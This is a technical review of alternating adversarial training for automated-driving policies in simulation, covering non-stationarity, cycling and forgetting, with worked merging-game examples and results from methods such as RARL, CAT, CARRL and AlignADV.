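# Non-stationarity, cycling and forgetting when driving policies and adversarial traffic are trained in alternation

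## Training a driving policy and adversarial traffic in turns

Engineers use adversarial training to make the controller of an automated vehicle more robust. The controller practises in simulation against traffic that learns to make it fail. This controller, called the *driving policy*, is a neural network that takes in sensor readings and route information and outputs steering and acceleration for one vehicle. The *adversary* is a second learned program, which usually controls one or more of the surrounding vehicles. Because serious accidents are rare, a policy that trains only on recorded traffic meets so few near-collisions that a dangerous habit barely lowers its average score, whereas an adversary can produce thousands of dangerous situations.

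Engineers often train a driving policy and its adversary in turns. They update the driving policy for a while against a fixed adversary, then freeze the driving policy and update the adversary, then swap again. A *round* consists of one update phase for each side. Each side learns against an opponent that will soon change. As a result, training can cycle, with each new policy beating only the latest opponent, or the driving policy can lose its defence against attacks it once handled. Researchers in game-playing AI know both problems well and developed most of the remedies.

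### The driving task as a game

*CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a fairly typical set-up. It imports 500 recorded nine-second scenes of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset into the MetaDrive simulator. The driving policy controls one car, and in ordinary training the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. At each time step the policy receives the reward $R = d - \eta c$, where $d$ is its progress towards the destination, $c$ is 1 if it has hit something and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the penalty for a collision.

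Reinforcement learning finds a policy for such a task by trial and error. The program runs many episodes, then adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions. A policy assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. The best policy has the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of an episode's rewards, each multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for the step $t$ at which it arrives. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

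Once a second learner enters, the task becomes a two-player Markov game. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$(S, A_1, A_2, P, r, \gamma, s_0).$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, which in driving means the road and the positions and speeds of everything on it. $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the actions open to the driving policy and to the adversary. $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. The reward to the driving policy is $r$, the discount factor is $\gamma$ as before, and $s_0$ is the distribution of starting states. Write $\mu$ for the driving policy, $\nu$ for the adversary, and $T$ for the number of steps in an episode. The driving policy's expected return is then

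$$J(\mu,\nu) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a^1_t$ and $a^2_t$ are the two actions. In the *zero-sum* version the adversary receives $-r$ at every step, so whatever one side gains the other loses. The training objective is

$$\max_\mu \min_\nu J(\mu,\nu).$$

The objective is to find the adversary that hurts each driving policy most, then choose the policy whose worst case is least bad. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) and *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) state the same objective for driving, with the minimum taken over generated traffic scenes. In CAT, the minimum is taken only over realistic traffic, because a policy that has learned to dodge impossible manoeuvres is of little use on a road.

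### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

A *best response* is the policy that scores highest against a fixed opponent. Finding one is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, because a fixed opponent can be treated as part of the environment.

A *pure strategy* is a single policy, and a *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over policies, from which the player draws one before the episode begins. In rock-paper-scissors, a player with a pure strategy, such as always choosing rock, loses every game to an opponent who has noticed. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, a player who chooses each option with probability one third scores 0 on average against any opponent. Many driving policies already draw each steering command at random from a bell curve around a preferred value, but this is no substitute for a mixed strategy, because a single bell curve cannot put half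 its weight on a hard left and half on a hard right.

An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, possibly mixed, from which neither side gains by changing alone. In the zero-sum game, as Pinto and colleagues note from earlier theory, the equilibrium return $J^*$ satisfies

$$J^* = \max_\mu \min_\nu J(\mu,\nu) = \min_\nu \max_\mu J(\mu,\nu),$$

so it does not matter which side commits first. The equality depends on randomisation. With pure strategies only, whoever commits first at rock-paper-scissors gets −1 and whoever commits second gets 1; with mixtures both get 0.

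*Exploitability* measures how far a policy is from that safe level:

$$\text{exploitability}(\mu) = J^* - \min_\nu J(\mu,\nu).$$

Always choosing rock has exploitability 1, and choosing each move with equal probability has exploitability 0. In a driving simulator, nobody knows $J^*$ or can compute the exact minimum. Researchers can instead freeze the driving policy, train a new adversary against it and measure how far the return falls, as Pinto and colleagues did. This test can only understate the policy's weakness, because training may not find the strongest adversary.

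### The alternating procedure

The method of Pinto and colleagues, usually shortened to RARL, is the model for most later work. It runs as follows.

1. Give both policies random starting parameters.
2. Hold the adversary fixed. Run a batch of episodes in which both sides act, keep the states, the first player's actions and the first player's rewards, and use them to update the first player. Do this $N_\mu$ times.
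3. Hold the updated first player fixed. Run new episodes, keep the adversary's actions and rewards, and update the adversary. Do this $N_\nu$ times.
4. Go back to step 2, for $N_{\text{iter}}$ rounds in all, and return the last pair of policies.

The algorithm stops after a set number of rounds, although Pinto and colleagues describe the sequence as repeating until convergence. A handful of updates also moves a player only part of the way towards a best response. In step 2 the first player trains against the current adversary alone, so nothing rewards it for still beating the adversary of ten rounds ago.

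The RARL experiments used simulated robots, not traffic. The first player controlled the robots, and the adversary pushed their bodies with small forces. Tested without an adversary, the best RARL policy beat the best conventionally trained one on a running robot (a score of 5,444 against 5,093) and a walking one (5,854 against 5,418), and scored very slightly lower on a hopping and a swimming one. So alternation can produce good controllers, but these scores do not show whether the sequence of policies was approaching an equilibrium.

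*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) applied the procedure to lane keeping and lane changing on an empty road. The adversary disturbed the car's acceleration and steering by up to 20% of the maximum. The driving policy first had 5,000 iterations of ordinary training, while the adversary started untrained. Each then received five updates per round for 4,000 rounds.

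### Three designs that share a name

Papers apply the phrase "adversarial training" to at least three different schemes, and only some of them can cycle.

Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, trained two cars to cross a T-junction. They froze both cars and trained an adversarial car against one of them, then froze the adversary and retrained both cars once in its presence. One of the two adversaries they tested earned reward for leaving the road, with no bonus for collisions. It raised the cars' rates of collision with other cars from zero to 0.55 and 0.40, and retraining lowered them to 0.08 and 0.07. The other adversary earned reward for colliding, and retraining against it raised the rates from 0.19 and 0.10 to 0.26 and 0.39. Sharif and Marijan attribute this increase to deliberate crashes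 from which the cars mostly could not recover. Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, follow the same three training steps on a simulated highway, and *PCASim* (2026) also freezes its adversaries before the driving policies train against them.

This design cannot cycle, because each stage has a fixed opponent and the sequence ends before the adversary is trained again. It therefore doesn't show whether a new adversary could make the retrained driver fail as easily as the first one made the original fail. Sharif and Marijan leave retraining the adversary to future work.

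CAT repeatedly selects attacks from a fixed generator, a pre-trained traffic predictor. For each scene, the predictor generates 32 possible trajectories for one opposing vehicle. CAT compares each trajectory with the driving policy's five most recent runs through that scene and scores it by its plausibility under the predictor and its likelihood of ending in a collision, with a small discount for later collisions. The opposing vehicle then follows the highest-scoring trajectory while the driving policy trains against it. Selection takes about three seconds per scene, which is fast enough to repeat throughout training.

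Re-selecting the attacks throughout training seems to reduce crashes. On 100 held-out scenes with CAT-generated attacks, policies trained on plain recordings crashed in 43% of episodes, those trained on attacks chosen once in advance crashed in 37%, and those trained on continually re-selected attacks crashed in 28%. The test attacks came from the same generator as the training attacks, which favours the last group. But that group also crashed least in ordinary recorded traffic, at 13% against 20% for policies trained on plain recordings.

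*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* describes loops of this kind as a "co-evolution" of agent and environment. In CAT, only the driving policy learns, since the predictor's parameters never change. Training can still cycle because the choice of attack depends on the current policy. Suppose the policy learns to handle a cut-in from the left, so the program switches to a late brake ahead. While practising on that, the policy gets worse at the cut-in, and the program switches back. The fixed set of 32 trajectories limits the damage because the attacking side cannot forget any of them, but the driving policy can still forget how to handle them. One could not tell from final crash rates whether this had happened.

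RARL, the lane-changing study of Ma and colleagues, and *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) update both learners repeatedly. In the last of these, the adversary falsifies the driving policy's observations instead of steering other cars. This design is the most exposed to non-stationarity, cycling and forgetting, because both learners keep changing and either can return to an old strategy or lose a skill. An adversary that has stopped using an attack may have to learn it again from scratch, and until it does, the driving policy gets no practice against that attack.

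### Why the adversary's reward is often not the exact opposite

In a *general-sum* game the two rewards need not add up to zero. Many driving studies choose this form, for several reasons.

A driving reward covers more than safety, so an adversary that merely minimises it may settle for making the ride slow or uncomfortable, as Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*. This could easily happen with the reward that Wei and colleagues use, which at each step gives the driving policy its speed as a fraction of a reference maximum, minus 1 for a collision. Holding the car at a standstill for two steps therefore reduces the policy's reward more than the collision penalty does, not counting any reward lost because a crash ends the episode. Both groups reward the adversary only for safety failures. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization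 for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which updates both sides in turns, instead keeps the adversary's objective tied to the driver's full return, on the grounds that a collision-only attacker misses failures such as leaving the road.

An unrestricted adversary can also be too strong to learn from. Mei and colleagues explain that when a crash is unavoidable, the driving policy receives a large penalty whatever it does, so the episode gives no information about which action was better. They restrict the generator to scenes that at least one policy could survive. In *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024) build the restriction into the reward. Their adversary, a "teacher", is rewarded when the "student" crashes and penalized when it cannot get through the scene itself without a collision. They prove that a student in equilibrium with such a teacher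 handles every scene that has a reasonably realistic solution, but they do not prove that training reaches this equilibrium.

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2023) observe in *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow* that a zero-sum adversary may break traffic rules by swerving into the oncoming lane and ramming the car. They keep the zero-sum reward but limit what the adversary controls. Srinivasan and colleagues instead change the reward, giving the adversary 1 if only the driving policy's car crashes, 0.5 if both crash, −1 if only the adversary crashes, and 0 otherwise.

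Ma and colleagues tried both forms. With a zero-sum reward, driving policies became too timid, failed early and never recovered, or overfit to an adversary that always applied the strongest disturbances it could. They then gave the adversary a bonus for keeping its disturbances small, which is a mild departure from zero-sum. If the driving policy couldn't affect the bonus, subtracting the bonus from the driver's reward would make the game zero-sum again without changing any best response. In a real episode the driving policy does have some effect, because an early crash cuts the bonus short. The game is further from zero-sum when the adversary is rewarded only for collisions and the driver is also rewarded for speed. In general, no similar adjustment can make that game zero-sum while keeping the best responses the same.

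Several convergence guarantees assume zero-sum payoffs, so they may be of little use for predicting the outcome of training in a general-sum game. In such a game, different equilibria can give the driving policy different returns, and the policy with the best worst-case return need not belong to any equilibrium.

### Three terms for what can go wrong

*Non-stationarity* means that each side's learning problem changes as the other side learns, which happens even when training makes real progress. *Cycling* means that the sides return to earlier strategies, so each new policy beats the latest opponent but neither side improves overall. *Forgetting* means that a policy gets worse against an opponent or condition it once handled. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), for example, performance under an alternating "arms race" fell to its lowest at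 the fourth iteration as the system lost its ability to cope with the clean environment.

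## Non-stationarity in alternating training

A frozen adversary is part of the driving policy's environment, so its choices help to determine what each driving action leads to. Let $\nu(a^2 \mid s)$ be the probability that the adversary chooses action $a^2$ in state $s$. The next state and the expected reward after the driving policy's action $a^1$ then follow

$$P_\nu(s' \mid s, a^1) = \sum_{a^2} \nu(a^2 \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a^1, a^2), \qquad r_\nu(s, a^1) = \sum_{a^2} \nu(a^2 \mid s)\, r(s, a^1, a^2).$$

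These two functions, together with the states, the actions and the discount factor, make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard one-player learning problem. An update that turns $\nu$ into $\nu'$ replaces $P_\nu$ and $r_\nu$ with $P_{\nu'}$ and $r_{\nu'}$, so the same steering command in the same traffic situation can now have a different outcome. This replacement of one decision process by another is called non-stationarity. In strict alternation, it happens only between the driving policy's training phases.

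An adversary may instead falsify what the driving policy observes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that freezing such an adversary leaves the policy with a partially observable decision process, in which the best policy may need to remember earlier observations. This is harder to solve, but the problem stays fixed until the adversary's next update.

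Two other effects can look like non-stationarity. First, a policy changes its own data as it learns. For example, it meets fewer near-collisions once it brakes earlier. But $P_\nu$ stays the same, so every recorded transition remains an accurate sample of the simulator's behavior. Second, a fixed simulator can be random, giving different outcomes for the same action in the same state. The frequencies of those outcomes do not change, so more data will average the randomness out. To check for non-stationarity, one can freeze the driving policy and run it in the same starting scenes before and after the adversary's phase. If its average return changes by more than sampling error, the decision process has changed.

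### What goes stale after an adversary update

Many reinforcement-learning programs train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate future return. The *advantage* of an action is its estimated return minus the current policy's average return from the same state. Updates make actions with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a car on a slip road can merge now or wait. A successful merge earns 1, a crash earns −1 and waiting always earns 0.4. The old adversary blocks 10% of merges and the updated one blocks 60%. Every block causes a crash. The driving policy currently merges half the time.

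| | Old adversary | New adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Value of merging | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Value of waiting | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average value under the policy | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Advantage of merging | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Advantage of waiting | −0.2 | +0.3 |

A critic trained only against the old adversary still assigns merging an advantage of +0.2, so the next update makes merging more likely even though it is now a bad choice.

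Some methods take the return from fresh episodes and use the critic only for the average, so a stale critic affects them less, but it can still mislead them. With a stale average of 0.6, waiting scores −0.2 and merging scores −0.8, so over a large batch the policy still shifts towards waiting. But a small batch that happens to contain almost only waits pushes the policy away from waiting, because waiting's score is negative.

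Stored transitions make the problem last longer. An *off-policy* learner trains on random samples from a replay buffer of past transitions, whereas an *on-policy* learner uses each batch once or a few times and then discards it. In the example, the critic's estimate for merging settles at a weighted average of 0.8 and −0.2. It drops below the 0.4 for waiting only when more than 40% of the stored merges come from the new adversary. Reaching that share can take a long time. Fan and colleagues list a buffer of one million transitions and 3,000 training episodes of at most 30 steps. If that is all the training, it produces at most 90,000 transitions, so the buffer never fills and no old transitions are discarded.

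*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier alternating methods for falsified observations stayed on-policy because each side's data depended on the other's changing policy. Those methods also needed twice as many simulator steps, because each side collected its own episodes. The paper's method does not train a separate adversary. It computes the attack from the agent's own critic, because in a zero-sum game the adversary's value is the negative of the agent's. The method therefore would not carry over directly to an adversary that earns reward only for collisions.

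### How many updates per phase

A long phase gives the critic time to adapt to the current opponent and brings the learner close to a best response, but only to that opponent. A long phase against the adversary that blocks 10% of merges ends with a policy that merges every time and no longer collects any experience of waiting.

Short phases avoid this, but the adversary then changes before the driving policy can accurately estimate the value of its options. Suppose the adversary blocks 25% of merges, and a merge returns 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it is blocked. Merging then has an expected return of 0.5, compared with, say, 0.4 for waiting. Reducing the standard error of the merge estimate to 0.05, half the gap between the two options, takes about 300 merges. If the adversary changes after 30, the driving policy is mostly learning from noise.

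Schott and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their survey. They treat simultaneous training as the limiting case of alternation, with one update per phase, which uses data efficiently but increases non-stationarity. At the other extreme, over-optimising against a fixed adversary leads to forgetting and oscillation. They report that practitioners typically give the adversary more updates than the agent.

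Alternating training can fail badly in driving. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a driving policy to merge onto a highway while an adversary controlled how aggressively another car accelerated. With a zero-sum reward and three adversary updates for each driving update, the adversary learned within about 20 iterations to block the lane before the merging car could enter. The driving policy's reward fell to the lowest possible value and stayed there, and the final policy drove into the end of the ramp. The training problem had stopped changing by then, but the driving policy could learn nothing from it because merging was impossible.

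Training also depends on when the adversary is introduced. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that introducing it at the start left the agent unable to earn any reward, so the agent first trained alone until it had basic skills. Ma and colleagues similarly trained their lane-changing policy before introducing an adversary.

There is little evidence on the best phase length. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used one update per side "for simplicity", and Wei and colleagues do not report their phase length. A sensible minimum is probably the time the critic needs to recover from the last swap, which one can measure by comparing its predictions with fresh returns.

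### Repairs to the learner

The simplest fix is to discard old data. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes early systems that switched replay off or kept only recent transitions. It is doubtful that this helps. In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues trained teams of three or five soldiers in the video game StarCraft, with a separate learner for each soldier. The enemy followed a fixed program, so the non-stationarity came from teammates. In every setting, learners without replay did worse than learners that replayed stale data without any correction, because too little variety in the data harmed learning more than stale data did.

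Foerster and colleagues then tried reweighting. They stored the probability with which the other agents had chosen their actions, and multiplied each transition's training loss by

$$w = \frac{\nu_{\text{now}}(a^2 \mid s)}{\nu_{\text{then}}(a^2 \mid s)}.$$

In the merging example, a stored merge that the old adversary blocked gets weight 0.6/0.1 = 6, and one it let through gets 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44. The weighted average of the old merges is then −0.2, the correct value against the new adversary. The engineer controls both sides in simulation, so the probabilities are available.

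Reweighting can give estimates with high variance. The 10% of merges that ended in a block now carry 60% of the weight, so a few unusual samples can swing the estimate. Foerster and colleagues capped the weights at 2, which would move the estimate in the example from −0.2 to 0.33, just below the 0.4 for waiting. Reweighting also can't help with a manoeuvre that the old adversary never tried, since the buffer contains no examples of it. In StarCraft, reweighting gave feed-forward networks, which have no memory, a slight improvement over plain replay.

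Labelling the data worked better. If the critic's input included the other agents' policies, its learning problem would stop changing, because each combination of state and policies has one correct value. A whole neural network is far too large an input, but the critic only has to distinguish the policies that produced the stored data. Foerster and colleagues therefore added the training iteration and the current rate of random exploration to the input. Feed-forward networks improved greatly, and adding reweighting gave no extra benefit. Networks with memory gained less, and nothing in the three-soldier game, apparently because they could already infer the stage of training from how randomly their teammates moved.

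In alternating training, the label could be the round number, which identifies the frozen adversary exactly. Only the critic should receive it, because the critic is not needed after training, while the driving policy must work on the road, where there is no round number. The StarCraft result may not transfer fully. Teammates who share a goal tend to improve steadily, so a critic can interpolate between nearby iterations, but an adversary may switch abruptly from one kind of attack to another.

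Another repair is to limit how far a policy moves at each update. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy algorithm, compares the new probability of an action with the old one and removes any incentive to push their ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If the ratio stays within that band, an adversary that blocks 10% of merges could reach at most 12% after one update and would need ten updates to reach 60%. The driving policy's decision process also changes slowly, because for any state and action, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the next state cannot exceed the distance between the adversary's old and new action distributions. But the limit applies to each update separately, so the adversary can still change a lot over a long phase. The limit also doesn't correct an advantage with the wrong sign.

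Huang and colleagues instead build the opponent's reaction into the update. Write $\theta$ for the driving policy's parameters and $\psi^*(\theta)$ for those of the adversary's best response. Their gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial \psi},$$

where the last term accounts for how the adversary will shift when the driving policy does. On a simulated lunar lander whose adversary delayed the controls, this rule gave steadier training and less variable results than ordinary updates at ratios of 1:1 or 1:3, with the same rewards throughout. The cost of the extra term grows with the square of the number of parameters, which is a serious obstacle for large driving networks.

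### IGCARL and CARRL: constraints on the driving policy

Two recent driving methods directly address instability in adversarial training. In both, the adversary perturbs the driving policy's inputs rather than driving any cars. The task is an unprotected left turn in the SUMO traffic simulator. The policy controls only acceleration and observes its own motion and that of the six nearest vehicles.

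Fan and colleagues, who published IGCARL in October 2025, argue that a policy training under attack can mistake perturbed observations for clean ones and so drift in its behaviour in normal traffic, and that the changing attacks destabilise training further. IGCARL adds two constraints. The policy's action on a clean observation must have a low expected collision cost according to the adversary's critic, and its actions on clean and perturbed versions of the same observation must stay close. The adversary's critic learned from earlier driving policies, so the collision constraint can become outdated.

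Without attacks, IGCARL completed every turn. When the adversary could shift each input by up to 0.03, IGCARL succeeded in 74.5% of episodes, against 57.3% for DARRL, an earlier method that also trains on falsified observations. At 0.05, IGCARL succeeded in 87.2% and DARRL in 68.2%. At 0.01, IGCARL was slightly behind, with 96.0% against 97.4%. Both methods did better at 0.05 than at 0.03, which is odd because the larger limit allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. Unless the tested policies differed, the attack at 0.05 was not the strongest available. Fan and colleagues illustrate the effect of removing each constraint with single driving situations and give no success rates, so how much the constraints contribute is unknown.

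CARRL, which Wei and colleagues published in January 2026, alternates between training the driving policy and the adversary, and lets the adversary attack in at most five steps per episode of up to 30 steps. They reason that constant attacks would dominate the driving policy's experience and make learning unstable. Because attacks are rare, CARRL stores attacked and clean transitions in separate buffers and draws half of every training batch from each buffer. A consistency constraint, applied only to attacked samples, limits how much a perturbation can change the driving policy's distribution over actions. The adversary learns with PPO, while the driving policy uses an off-policy algorithm.

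Without attacks, CARRL also completed every turn. Its success rates under attack were 96.3% at a limit of 0.03, 95.6% at 0.05 and 61.3% at 0.07, compared with 68.0%, 48.2% and 38.7% for the best rival at each limit. The comparison favours CARRL because the rivals had not trained against this adversary. CARRL also drove more slowly, at 11.0 metres per second in clean traffic compared with 13.0 for plain PPO, which may explain some of its safety.

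The closest thing to an ablation is a variant of CARRL whose training adversary could attack at every step. It did clearly worse than CARRL in clean traffic and under sparse attacks, which Wei and colleagues attribute to a shortage of clean samples. Under constant attacks, CARRL had a 26.8% lower collision rate than the variant but also a 6.5% lower success rate. The comparison supports limiting the attacks, but it does not separate the effect of the two buffers from that of the constraint.

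The consistency constraints probably reduce non-stationarity. If the driving policy acts almost the same whether or not the adversary has altered its inputs, a change in the adversary has little effect on what happens next. This approach does not carry over to adversarial traffic, because the policy should act differently when another car really does cut in.

### When stored scenarios stop being hard

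The difficulty of a stored traffic scene depends on the driving policy, so it changes as the policy learns, even though the scene's trajectories are fixed. A program that selects scenes for their difficulty therefore faces the same non-stationarity as an adversary trained against the policy.

Mei and colleagues tested ways of keeping up with the changing policy in June 2026. Every 25,000 steps of a million-step training run, their method AlignADV predicts the current policy's chance of success in each stored scene, without running the scene. It bases this prediction partly on the policy's actions in 149 standard situations, called a "behavioural fingerprint", and partly on how the policy would act in states that an earlier version met in that scene. It then selects scenes with a lower predicted chance of success more often. The predictions are correct about 73% of the time. In the tenth of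 cases where the predicted chance of failure is highest, the policy fails 88.5% of the time.

Mei and colleagues compared this with random selection, a fixed ranking by complexity and risk, and selection based on the policy's past results. All four methods used the same generator of survivable attacks.

| Selection of scenes | Crash rate, normal traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic | Steps to a crash rate below 16% in normal traffic |
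|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.8% | 33.3% | 692,842 |
| Fixed ranking | 14.7% | 35.5% | 876,497 |
| Past results | 14.9% | 35.0% | 913,249 |
| Predicted success | 11.8% | 31.4% | 564,274 |

Selecting scenes by past results worked no better than selecting them at random, and the policy took longer to reach the safety threshold. We would expect this if difficulty ratings go out of date quickly, but the evidence is indirect because Mei and colleagues do not report how many scenes changed from hard to easy or back. The gain in adversarial traffic is also smaller than the variation between training runs. Their 40.6% saving in training steps combines the new generator with the new selection method, and selection alone saves about 19%.

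The fingerprints differed greatly between early and late training but hardly at all between late checkpoints. This shows that the driver changes most early in training, so difficulty ratings should become outdated fastest then. The predictor stays frozen during training, and Mei and colleagues leave updating it to future work. AlignADV also keeps at most five adversarial variants of each scene and deletes the oldest first. If the policy later loses the ability to handle a deleted attack, the predictor cannot flag it.

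## Cycling between best responses

Alternating training can cycle without making progress even if the data is fresh, the critic is accurate, and every phase ends in an exact best response. A game with two choices on each side is enough to show how.

### The merging game

A car on a slip road has to merge next to another car, which the adversary controls. The driving policy can merge ahead of that car or behind it. The adversary can speed up, which closes the gap in front of its car, or slow down, which closes the gap behind. These illustrative numbers give the driving policy's success rate:

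| | Front gap closed | Rear gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Merge behind | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The adversary wants the merge to fail, so the game is zero-sum. Suppose the driving policy starts out merging ahead.

1. The adversary learns to close the front gap. The success rate falls to 0.2.
2. The driving policy learns to merge behind. The success rate rises to 0.8.
3. The adversary learns to close the rear gap. The success rate falls to 0.4.
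4. The driving policy learns to merge ahead again. The success rate rises to 0.9, and the next adversary phase repeats step 1.

Each phase looks like a success, because the side being trained improves its score by at least 0.4. But after a thousand rounds the driving policy is still one of the same two policies, and each has a serious weakness.

The score against the latest adversary is also a poor guide to when to stop, because a policy with a higher final score can be less robust. Stopping after step 4 gives the policy that merges ahead, which scores 0.9, but a new adversary can lower that to 0.2. Stopping after step 2 gives the policy that merges behind, which scores 0.8, and a new adversary can lower that only to 0.4.

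Each phase of driver training here also removes the defence against the previous attack, so the cycle involves forgetting. A larger network would not help, because a car cannot merge both ahead of another car and behind it.

### The equilibrium

Let the driving policy merge ahead with probability $p$. Its success rate is then

$$0.2p + 0.8(1-p) = 0.8 - 0.6p$$

if the adversary closes the front gap, and

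$$0.9p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.5p$$

if it closes the rear gap. The first expression falls as $p$ grows and the second rises, so the worst case is best where they are equal. That gives $p = 4/11$ and a success rate of $6.4/11$, or about 0.58, whatever the adversary does.

The same calculation works for the adversary. If it closes the front gap with probability $q$, merging ahead succeeds at a rate of $0.9 - 0.7q$ and merging behind at $0.4 + 0.4q$. These rates are equal at $q = 5/11$, where both are about 0.58, so no driving policy can do better against this mixture.

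Always merging ahead therefore has an exploitability of about 0.38, and always merging behind about 0.18. A driver who picked one of the two at random with equal probability, which is how often each appears in the cycle, would be sure of 0.5. That beats either pure policy but falls short of 0.58. (Fictitious play, which trains each side against the opponent's average past behaviour, does approach the right proportions in this game.)

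Nothing in training moves the policies towards this equilibrium. Once the adversary closes the front gap with probability 5/11, merging ahead and merging behind succeed equally often, so the driving policy's success rate is the same at 4/11 as at any other probability.

### A safe option that alternation misses

Suppose the driving policy has a third choice, waiting for a later gap, which succeeds 60% of the time against either attack. Always waiting then has the best guarantee of any policy, slightly above the 58% of the best mixture of the two merges, and it needs no randomness.

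Alternating best responses never lead the driving policy to wait. Waiting scores 0.6 against either attack, while merging behind scores 0.8 when the front gap is closed and merging ahead scores 0.9 when the rear gap is closed. Even a driving policy that starts out waiting will stop doing so. Both attacks work equally well against a waiting car, so the adversary may choose either one, and the driving policy then switches to the merge that scores higher against that attack.

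Waiting is a best response only to a mixture of attacks. Merging ahead is better if the adversary closes the front gap less than 3/7 of the time, and merging behind is better if it does so more than half the time. Waiting is best between those limits. When the adversary closes the front gap 5/11 of the time, waiting beats both merges by only about 0.018, so a learner needs thousands of episodes of each option to detect the difference reliably.

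Engineers may want a deterministic driving policy, one that always does the same thing in the same situation. Such policies are exploitable in the game with two choices. In the game with three choices, a deterministic policy is optimal, but alternation still fails to find it. To learn that policy, the driver needs to train against a mix of opponents, though it does not need to randomise its own choices.

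The proportions matter too. With an equal mix of the two attacks, waiting only ties with merging behind.

### Small steps instead of full best responses

The four-step cycle assumes that every phase ends in a full best response. At the other extreme, each side takes one small gradient step at a time. The merging game with two choices is convenient for studying this, because its success rate simplifies to

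$$0.58 - 1.1\left(p - \tfrac{4}{11}\right)\left(q - \tfrac{5}{11}\right).$$

Write $x = p - 4/11$ and $y = 5/11 - q$. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, the game is then

$$f(x, y) = xy,$$

where the driving policy adjusts $x$ to raise $f$ and the adversary adjusts $y$ to lower it. The equilibrium is at $(0, 0)$. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, analyse the same function as a toy model of image generators that train against a detector of fake images.

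If both sides step at the same moment, with step size $\eta$, the updates are

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta x_t.$$

Squaring and adding gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

The distance from the equilibrium therefore grows at every step, because each step is tangent to a circle around the equilibrium and ends slightly outside that circle. With $\eta = 0.1$, one full cycle takes about 63 steps and increases the distance by about 37%.

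In alternating training the adversary responds to the driving policy's new position:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta x_{t+1}.$$

This small change stops the outward spiral. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, show that alternating steps conserve a kind of energy. In this example it is $x^2 + y^2 + \eta xy$, as substituting the updates confirms. For any $\eta$ below 2, the points with a given energy form an ellipse around the equilibrium, so the two policies move round that ellipse without spiralling in or out. Bailey and colleagues also prove that in larger games of the same form, with small enough steps, the path from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often.

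In the merging game, the orbit is a slow version of the four-step cycle. While the adversary favours the rear gap, the driving policy shifts towards merging ahead. Once the policy merges ahead too often, the adversary shifts towards the front gap, and the cycle continues.

With alternating steps, the average of the positions approaches the equilibrium even though the positions themselves keep orbiting it. The deviations roughly cancel over a full orbit, so only the latest, incomplete orbit contributes an error to the average. Gidel and colleagues prove that this error shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. With simultaneous steps, the average diverges.

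These results allow $x$ and $y$ to take any value, but probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) add that restriction in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*. They prove the same rate for the average when the steps are small and the game has an equilibrium in which both sides give every action a positive probability. The merging game with two choices has such an equilibrium, but the version with waiting does not, because its equilibrium never uses either merge. For that version, they guarantee the rate only for runs that are already close to an equilibrium.

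RARL and its successors return the last policy, which is a problem for a driving engineer because that policy is only one point in the cycle. Averaging the weights of networks saved during training would not fix this, because a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights. If one network merges ahead of another car and a second merges behind it, a network with weights halfway between theirs may drive into the car's side. Playing the average strategy would require saving policies throughout training and drawing one at random for each episode.

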